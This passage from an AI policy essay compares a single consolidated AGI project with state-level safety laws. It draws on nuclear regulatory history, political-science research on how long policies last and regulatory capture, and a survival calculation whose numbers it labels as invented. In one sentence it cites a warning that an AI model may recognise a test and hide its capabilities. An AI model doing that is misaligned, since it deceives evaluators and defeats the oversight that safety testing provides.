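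But people can gain from cutting safety even without a competitor. A director may want to meet a deadline the president has announced, and a contractor may earn a bonus for finishing early. In Belfield's version, the companies would still profit from the models, because he thinks they wouldn't cooperate willingly otherwise. They would have a commercial reason to press for an early release from inside the project, and without an outside rule they would need to persuade only the project's leaders.

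### Hadshar and Davidson's case against

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the main objections in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but they are very uncertain.

They think a single project could either ease or increase the pressure from China. If the US pooled all its computing power, it might build a larger lead, which could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own, by trying harder to steal American models, or even by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Pausing would also be politically harder if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, even if the US had a comfortable lead.

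Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) strengthen this objection in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find little public evidence that China is racing to build AI far beyond human ability, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing AI development as a race. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. A project with that goal could create the foreign competition that its leaders later cite as a reason to skip a safety test.

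Hadshar and Davidson also expect some racing within the project, because teams could compete with one another for money, computing power or credit. They point out that competition between companies sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A single project would lose these benefits, and regulation might curb much of the harmful racing anyway.

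Hadshar and Davidson are most concerned about concentrated power. With no competing project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would also work more closely with the US government, making it harder for each to check the other. Designers could add checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson argue that the project could abandon these more easily, because they would be policy choices and a project without competitors would not need them to survive. They say they have seen no convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks once it became enormously powerful. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

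The objections to a single project are weaker if governments would regulate several competing companies badly. Hadshar and Davidson assume governments could regulate them fairly well, and they admit they would be wrong if this proved very unlikely. The record of American bills since 2024 gives some reason to doubt their assumption. They also think that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

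### Controls on an international project

Newer proposals try to answer the question about power by dividing control between countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its project on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

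This proposal also relies on physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model and divide it among the nine founders, so that nobody could use it unless six agreed. A government that abandoned the rules would still lack the other pieces of the model. This is a much stronger safeguard than a promise, but if the US controlled the building, it could copy a model before the project encrypted it.

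The list of major decisions includes a model's basic aims, its deployment and any release of its weights, but does not mention pausing or resuming training. Unless the founders added that decision, the US could overrule its partners on a question that matters greatly for safety, and the partners would have to use the switches. The proposal describes many of its own details as almost certainly wrong and lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power as remaining worries.

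Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a global project as a condition for relaxing an international limit on training. Signatories could keep restricting the project, and companies would no longer race one another. But he warns that the project could become powerful relative to any one country, which would make governments reluctant to create it. Countries could also leave. None of the treaties he surveys specifies when its purpose has been achieved, and most focus on how a member can withdraw. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, under a clause allowing withdrawal for "extraordinary events".

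### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already let one agency develop a dangerous technology and judge its safety. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave it control of nuclear materials and weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build nuclear power plants and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and protecting the public from it.

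These duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 the AEC's own panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little evidence that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and did not publish the panel's report. In 1957 Congress established the committee by law and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications. Some of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

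The dispute over emergency cooling did the AEC the most damage. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks, an emergency system has to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the model core. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria that relied heavily on calculations, and kept licensing plants.

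The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded by academics in Massachusetts, challenged the criteria. Public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Under questioning, engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories said they doubted the criteria. In December 1973 the AEC tightened them, in part by lowering the maximum temperature for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

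Nobody had repealed a safety rule, but the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators depended for their evidence on its reactor development division, which controlled the money for safety research and cared more about building a new type of reactor. A consolidated AI project could easily repeat this arrangement, with the people who want a new model also deciding how many staff and how much computing power the testers get. Outsiders learned how far the commission's experts disagreed with it by questioning them in public, which a secret AI project would be unlikely to allow.

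The AEC took safety research away from the division in 1973, but Congress had lost patience and split the agency through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian reactors and had its own research office, while another agency took over development and weapons. Safety was only part of the reason for the split, because the oil crisis had also made politicians want a single agency for energy research. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

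### The weapons plants

Congress did not give the NRC authority over the nuclear weapons plants. The AEC's successors (from 1977, the Department of Energy) continued to set the plants' safety rules and check whether contractors followed them. Of the nuclear cases, this one most resembles a consolidated AI project, because the plants had no domestic rivals, worked in secret and faced constant pressure to keep up with the Soviet Union.

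The results were poor. In December 1949 the operators of the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, in a test connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby learned of it only in 1986, when the department released old documents. Plutonium caught fire at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver in 1957 and 1969. In 1987 a National Research Council committee reported that the department relied almost entirely on contractors to find safety problems in its weapons-material reactors, and recommended outside oversight.

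In September 1988, more than 40 years after the AEC took over the plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in the yearly defence bill. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the board has up to five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it doesn't have to accept them. The board she proposes would have binding powers, a substantial improvement.

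An agency can resist oversight even from a board that only advises it. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to the department's sites and documents. Congress strengthened the board's right of access in a defence bill the following year, and the department then replaced the order. If the department had created the board by internal policy, it could have left the restriction in place.

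### Naval Reactors

The favourable case is Naval Reactors, the office that designs, tests and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme from its start in the late 1940s until 1982. He personally interviewed officers before admitting them, and his office controlled everything from reactor design to crew training. It belonged to both the Navy and the civilian agency responsible for nuclear energy, so a naval commander who wanted to move faster could not overrule it.

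The programme reports that its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident. This is its own account, but a serious accident aboard a ship that visits foreign ports would have been hard to hide. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. Neither loss appears to have begun with the reactor, although *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency and left the crew without enough power to surface.

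Rickover had dominated the programme for so long that his retirement could have ended its standards. On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which made the director responsible for reactor safety, required the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and set an eight-year term. The secretaries of the Navy and of Energy must both agree to end that term early. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until changed by law, so a later president could not revoke it alone, the way Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

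When Congress created the board for the weapons plants in 1988, it exempted Naval Reactors. Legislators had lost faith in the plants' internal safety system but were evidently satisfied with the one at Naval Reactors. But the fixed term has not kept every Naval Reactors director in place. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, less than three years after his appointment, to become head of the Navy.

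### Which features made the rules last

| | Atomic Energy Commission | Weapons plants | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the safety rules | The agency that promoted nuclear power | The department that needed the weapons, relying on contractors | The office that designs the reactors and trains their crews |
| Pressure against caution | A new industry that the agency wanted to grow | Production for the arms race with the Soviet Union | Naval operations and shipbuilding schedules |
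| Outside review | Advisory committee in law from 1957; public hearings | Little until 1988, then an advisory board | No outside regulator with power over it |
| Protection for the safety chief | None comparable | None comparable | Eight-year term from 1982, in law from 1984 |
| What happened | Congress split the agency in 1974 | Congress added an outside board in 1988 | The arrangement remains in force |

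Naval Reactors both promoted and regulated its reactors, as the AEC did, so combining the two roles does not by itself explain why the two organizations differed. Rickover campaigned hard for nuclear ships, but his office was responsible for its reactors throughout their working lives, and its crews slept near them. The Navy also needed ports to accept nuclear ships, and one serious accident could have closed many ports to them. At the AEC, private companies ran the power plants, and the people promoting the plants in Washington did not bear the consequences.

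The director's position mattered too. A technical expert with an eight-year term can refuse a request to skip a test and outlast the person who made it. The director is also hard to bypass because the law gives one office control of the designs, the training and the safety standards. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have a comparable legal veto, but its members would judge other people's work and depend on the project's teams for evidence, as the AEC's regulators did. A separate testing budget would help, as would long terms for the board and the head of safety.

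A fixed term of office gives less protection if the president ignores it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. A safety board whose members the president could remove at will would have trouble blocking a project the president wanted to hurry.

Naval Reactors is only one success, so its record should carry limited weight. Rickover shaped its habits for more than three decades before an executive order codified them, and the order may have preserved a careful culture that already existed. The weapons plants lacked such a culture despite decades of official safety rules, and an AI project would not inherit one.

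### How far the nuclear analogy carries

The analogy works best for the hardware. Frontier training needs large data centres and specialised chips, and Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. That makes it practical to bring the work into one project and to detect attempts to do it elsewhere. His argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power, so training methods that need much less would weaken it.

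The analogy is weaker on safety itself. Engineers can measure how hot a reactor's fuel gets, and the NRC's goal is a chance of large-scale core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Her proposed board would therefore have less reliable evidence than a nuclear regulator, and its warnings would be easier to dispute for people who wanted to proceed. Choosing the board's members would also be difficult, because experts disagree about what counts as expertise in catastrophic AI risk.

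Reactor designs also change slowly, so a standard that Naval Reactors adopted could still be useful a decade later. A rule about AI testing may be out of date within months, so a project would need to update its rules often, and each update would give someone a chance to weaken them. Congress could write the procedure for changing rules into law, including who must approve a change and who must see it, and leave the technical thresholds to the board.

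Scholars have therefore looked beyond nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that combine features of nuclear inspection with those of civil aviation, climate science and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Some of this work draws on arms control for cases where inspectors cannot verify compliance, and recommends openness and contact between experts instead. However, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, and Rendall and colleagues think an international AI monopoly would meet some of the same obstacles.

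The largest difference is that a project with AGI might be able to resist Congress. Congress could split the AEC and impose a board on the weapons plants because neither agency could stop it. Both depended on yearly budgets, and neither had technology that could help its leaders manipulate voters, watch opponents or do without their own staff. AGI might help a project's leaders do all three. Nuclear history provides evidence of how internal safety rules survive deadlines, secrecy and a foreign rival, but not of whether they would survive in an organisation that had become stronger than the legislature overseeing it.

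## Why some rules last, and how a single project compares

Naval Reactors kept its safety arrangements partly because Congress had put them into law. Political scientists' evidence on why some policies last comes mostly from taxes, health care and spending programmes, but it helps explain which AI rules survived between 2024 and 2026.

### Veto points protect the status quo

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared political systems by how easily each can change policy. He argued that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players (his term for those who control veto points) grows, as their views move further apart, and as the members of each one become more united. Unity matters because supporters of a change can usually win over some members of a divided chamber.

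In Tsebelis's scheme, a British government with a majority in Parliament is the only veto player, while presidential and federal systems have several. A frontier AI bill should therefore have been easier to pass in Britain than in any American state, yet ministers never introduced one. The theory covers how far a government can change policy, but not whether it wants to. Tsebelis found his predictions consistent with existing studies, but Angelova, Bäck and colleagues point out in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that most of the evidence covers a few reforms or a single country, because researchers struggle to identify which laws changed the status quo.

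Veto players protect the status quo, but only if at least one of them wants to keep it. California had no frontier safety law until September 2025, and the governor's veto helped keep it that way. The same veto can now block a repeal of SB 53. Colorado's governor had disliked his state's AI Act from the start, so his veto was no obstacle to replacing it.

Preemption bypasses a state's veto players, because Congress doesn't need the consent of the legislature that passed SB 53 or the governor who signed it. But federal legislation has its own veto players, and supporters of preemption have not yet won them all over. Biden's reporting duty had only one veto player, the president, who could end it without anyone else's consent.

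### What happens to laws after they pass

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress often restructured or ended these programmes, contrary to the common assumption that government programmes last for ever. This was especially likely when the party make-up of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

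The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that in each of its first ten years a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form, and a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. About 15 per cent ended within 20 years, but those that lasted a decade usually continued unchanged. He also cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law's risk of repeal rises over about its first ten years and that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported.

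If a spending programme had a 4.5 per cent risk of being changed each year, it would have a 79 per cent chance of getting through five years unchanged. AI rules have done worse so far. Colorado replaced its act two years after the governor signed it, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months. But spending programmes pay people who will defend them, while a safety rule mostly costs companies money.

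*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) asks why some major reforms last and others unravel. Patashnik studied six reforms, including the 1990s overhaul of federal procurement, that benefited the general public but lacked the backing of powerful interest groups. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that the reforms most likely to last were those that changed institutions or the way officials made policy.

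Patashnik told Grossmann that laws last longer when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide or weaken their opponents. A law is in danger when its benefits are spread thinly across the public and its costs fall heavily on a small group. Frontier safety rules closely fit this description because they impose costs on a few rich companies, and their main benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, which no voter will notice.

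His example of a law that survived but was weakened is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Congress kept the popular ban on charging sick people higher premiums, but repealed the requirement to buy insurance and cost controls that economists had thought especially important. Some of the act's main benefits took three or four years to arrive, while people saw the costs at once. The benefits of Illinois's audits will also be delayed, because the audits aren't due until 2028.

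Some AI rules could still build the support that Patashnik describes. Once Illinois requires yearly audits, auditing firms will hire staff and earn fees from the work, so they will have a reason to defend the requirement. They will have less reason to want strict audits, which might drive away clients. New York's new office has its own income from developers, and it is the kind of institutional change Kelman had in mind. The industry is also divided. Anthropic funds a group that supports safety rules, while OpenAI's president has funded the network opposing stricter state rules.

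Research on referendums suggests a different explanation. *How long do policy changes matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a policy has a half-life of about 50 years, which implies a yearly risk of ending of about 1.4 per cent if the risk is constant. It attributes this persistence to fading attention and finds no evidence that policies create their own support. If that is right, SB 53's survival depends more on people losing interest in it than on its gaining new allies. But attention to AI was still growing in 2026, and the law's opponents had tens of millions of dollars to spend on keeping the debate going.

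### How an industry shapes its own rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry's interests. A company with millions of dollars at stake will pay for lobbyists, while a voter who would lose a few dollars won't follow the debate. Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers relied on them and where railways had less to lose from competition from trucks.

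Regulatory capture can weaken a rule without making it worthless. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's theory of capture to California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative funded by a property developer. Technology companies worked to shape the bill instead of killing it, and lobbyists supplied some of the language that softened it. Dickinson opposes AI-specific statutes in general but concedes that the privacy law expanded users' rights and encouraged other places to consider similar laws.

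The AI companies don't fit Stigler's theory perfectly. He expected industries to seek regulation that kept competitors out, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The frontier laws support this observation, since SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers rather than on their smaller competitors.

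AI policy experts also worry more about weak or missing rules than about rules that protect large companies. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 of them about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record what experts believe and cannot measure how much a company changed a particular law. Still, agenda-setting would help explain why some proposals never become bills.

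#### Demands for more evidence

An industry can also delay a rule by asking for better evidence first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent arguments about AI with arguments against regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It asks readers to guess who wrote three passages calling for more certainty, which came from a cancer doctor testifying about smoking, an opponent of action on climate change, and Democrats in Congress writing to Newsom about SB 1047.

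Similar wording doesn't prove similar motives, since a governor who asks for evidence about a risk nobody has measured may simply want it. Casper and colleagues make an argument but don't test it statistically. They also raise a more specific concern about conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom chose for his expert group.

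California's experience only partly fits the theory of delay. Newsom's expert group reported within a year, and he then signed SB 53. The law follows much of the advice of Casper and colleagues, who want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose risks. But it left out SB 1047's audits and release ban, so the demand for evidence helped to postpone the duties that would have constrained companies most.

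#### What companies tell federal agencies

If companies captured regulators by flooding them with technical information, public comments on proposed rules should show it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, organisation and proposal.

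Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Businesses did not reliably cite their own work more often than others did, although a few organisations of several types cited theirs heavily. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators.

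Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied but didn't trace its effect on the final rules. Officials may pay attention to a comment without adopting it. In research they cite, Love analysed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Most of the AI rules in dispute since 2024 never went through public comment. Companies influenced them through letters, meetings and calls to legislators and governors, where nobody has to publish the sources. Comments would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because a federal official would write the minimum requirements.

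### The cases side by side

The table applies these ideas to the main cases. Its last column gives a rough count of each rule's main duties. The count treats a release ban the same as a reporting duty, so it understates what New York gave up.

| Rule | Stage at which opponents attacked | Instrument | Veto point used | Main duties kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK frontier AI bill | Before ministers introduced it | Leaving it out of the legislative programme | The government | None |
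| California's SB 1047 | After both houses passed it | Veto | Governor | None |
| Utah's HB 286 | In the legislature | White House letter | State senate | None |
| California's SB 53, July 2025 draft | In the legislature | Amendments | Legislature | 4 of 5; lost audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | After both houses passed it | Amendment as a condition of signing | Governor | 2 of 3; lost the release ban |
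| EU code of practice | Drafting | Lobbying and threats not to sign | The chairs and the Commission | All 4 disputed provisions, in part |
| Colorado's AI Act | Enacted, before its start date | Replacement law, with lawsuits pending | Legislature and governor | About 1 of 3; lost yearly assessments |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Enacted, before their start date | Amending law | Parliament and member states | All, but a year or more late |
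| EU duties for general-purpose models | Enacted, before enforcement began | Requests for a delay | None; the Commission refused | All |
| SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, as signed | Enacted | Federal preemption bills | None so far | All |
| Biden's reporting duty | In force | Revocation | President | None |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | In force | New version of its policy | The company | None |

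#### Are enacted rules harder to remove?

Opponents attacked six of these rules before they were final, and three of the rules failed while the other three were weakened. By contrast, legislators have not repealed any statute in the table without replacing it. Congress has also found it hard to remove state laws because, as Tsebelis argues, the veto points that help an industry block a bill also help a law's supporters keep it.

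Colorado counts against this explanation, because its act lost most of its duties after the governor had signed it. Legislators changed the act before it began to apply, as New York's did with the RAISE Act and the EU's did with the high-risk rules. Starting to apply a law may therefore matter more for its survival than signing it. Before a law applies, companies haven't built the systems to comply, nobody has seen it work, and opponents can present a retreat as a correction. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models both began to apply within about a year of their signing or entry into force, and neither has lost a duty since.

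#### Do rules last longer with support from regulated companies?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most of the largest developers signed the EU code, which made it harder for other developers to claim that nobody could comply. Patashnik expects reforms to divide their opponents in this way.

SB 1047 is the main case against the explanation that company support helps rules survive, because Newsom vetoed it despite support from Anthropic and Elon Musk. Companies are also more likely to endorse a rule that requires little of them, so their support may be a sign that the rule is light rather than the reason it survives.

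#### Do weak rules survive because they cost little?

The fates of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act suggest that light rules have a better chance of surviving. A company has less reason to fight a rule if it already does most of what the rule requires.

But Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53 and still failed. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI also weaken the explanation, because they carry heavy fines and kept their original enforcement date.

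SB 53 fits all three explanations. It is an enacted law, it had a large developer's support and it places little burden on that developer, so its survival can't show which mattered most. Illinois's audits will be a better test. If they begin on schedule in 2028 despite industry opposition, the case that only weak rules last will look much less convincing.

### Who could undo a floor, and who could undo a project's rules

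Different people could weaken a regulatory floor and a consolidated project. Removing a state law takes a legislature and governor, a court ruling or an act of Congress, and the regulated companies can't do it by themselves. A project's leaders could change most of its internal rules, though changing a charter that Congress put into law would involve as many veto players as changing any other federal statute.

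Ball, who argues for competing private regulators, warns that a single AI regulator would become a chokepoint where teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups that AI threatens could all lobby for rules in their favour. His main fear is that this lobbying would slow AI down. A single regulator could also help people who want to speed AI up, because they would have only one board to persuade. But supporters of caution would have only one board to watch, which is easier than following three state legislatures, Congress and the Commerce Department.

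The project could also change its internal rules as quickly as companies now change their safety frameworks, and much faster than a legislature can change a statute. This would help it tighten the rules after an accident, but would also make it dangerously easy to loosen them before a deadline.

The public would notice a change to a legal floor more easily than weak enforcement, because repeal takes a bill and a vote, and preemption would lead to arguments in open court. But a project handling military secrets could classify the rules themselves, much as the nuclear weapons plants hid accidents from their neighbours.

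The largest difference is what would remain if the safeguards were lost. If California, New York and Illinois all lost their laws, several developers would still have safety staff and published frameworks, those selling in Europe would still have to follow EU law, and rivals could still expose one another's failures. If a single project abandoned its charter, no other domestic developer could offer a safer model or employ the people who objected. An international project might retain some protection if its members held separate pieces of each model. Otherwise, the country would depend on Congress noticing the problem and still having the power to act.

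### A survival calculation with invented numbers

The comparison depends on how likely each arrangement is to survive, which nobody knows. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose each of three state safety laws has an independent 20 per cent chance of being removed each year. Each law then survives five years with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. All three are removed with probability (1 − 0.33)³, or about 0.30, so at least one survives with probability 0.70. Suppose there is also a separate 10 per cent chance each year that federal preemption removes all three. The chance of avoiding preemption for five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one law is still in force is 0.70 × 0.59, or 0.41.

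In this model, a single project's charter can fail in only one way. If its yearly chance of failure is c, it survives five years with probability (1 − c)⁵. This equals the floor's 0.41 when c is about 16 per cent, so a charter with a lower yearly risk would be more likely to last than the floor.

| Change to the starting numbers | Chance that at least one state law survives | Yearly risk at which the charter matches it |
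|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 16% |
| Each state law's yearly risk is 10% | 0.55 | 11% |
| Each state law's yearly risk is 30% | 0.25 | 24% |
| Yearly preemption risk is 5% | 0.54 | 12% |
| Yearly preemption risk is 20% | 0.23 | 26% |
| Only one state has a law | 0.19 | 28% |
| Five states have laws | 0.51 | 13% |
| The period is ten years | 0.10 | 21% |

Each extra state helps less than the one before, because preemption removes all the state laws at once. Even with a hundred states, the chance of survival could not rise above 0.59. Halving the preemption risk helps the floor more than adding two states does. A campaigner who accepted these numbers should therefore spend more on Congress than on passing a fourth state law, unless new state laws also make preemption less likely by giving more senators a home-state law to defend.

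The model's most optimistic assumption is that the three laws survive or fall independently, since one court ruling on compelled speech could weaken all of them. If they always fell together, having three laws would be no better than having one, and the chance of survival would drop to 0.19. If the other numbers were right, the true chance would probably be between 0.19 and 0.41.

The model also uses a constant yearly risk, whereas Ragusa and Birkhead found that the risk rises for about a decade. It counts every preemption as a loss, although the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws with a federal rule that is stronger in many respects. If half the preemption risk came from bills like that, the chance of having some binding rule after five years would be at least 0.54, provided the federal rule lasted.

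The model's most serious flaw is that it counts a rule as surviving regardless of what it still requires. It would count California's law alone as survival, even though that law requires no audits. If Illinois's audits are what matter, the relevant figure is 0.19, the chance that Illinois's law survives. The model also doesn't account for legislators keeping a law but removing much of its content, as happened in New York and Colorado.

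A rule's strength can matter more than its chance of survival. If a surviving state law reduced the risk of catastrophe by only 30 per cent as much as a project board with power to stop training, and had a 0.41 chance of lasting five years, its expected protection at that point would be 0.41 × 0.30, or 0.12 of the board's. The project's charter would then do equally well with a 34 per cent yearly risk of being lost. But if the board nearly always approved what the project's leaders wanted, and provided only half the protection of a state law, the charter's yearly risk would have to be below 4 per cent to do better than the law. A charter could also remain formally in force for decades after the board had stopped refusing anything.
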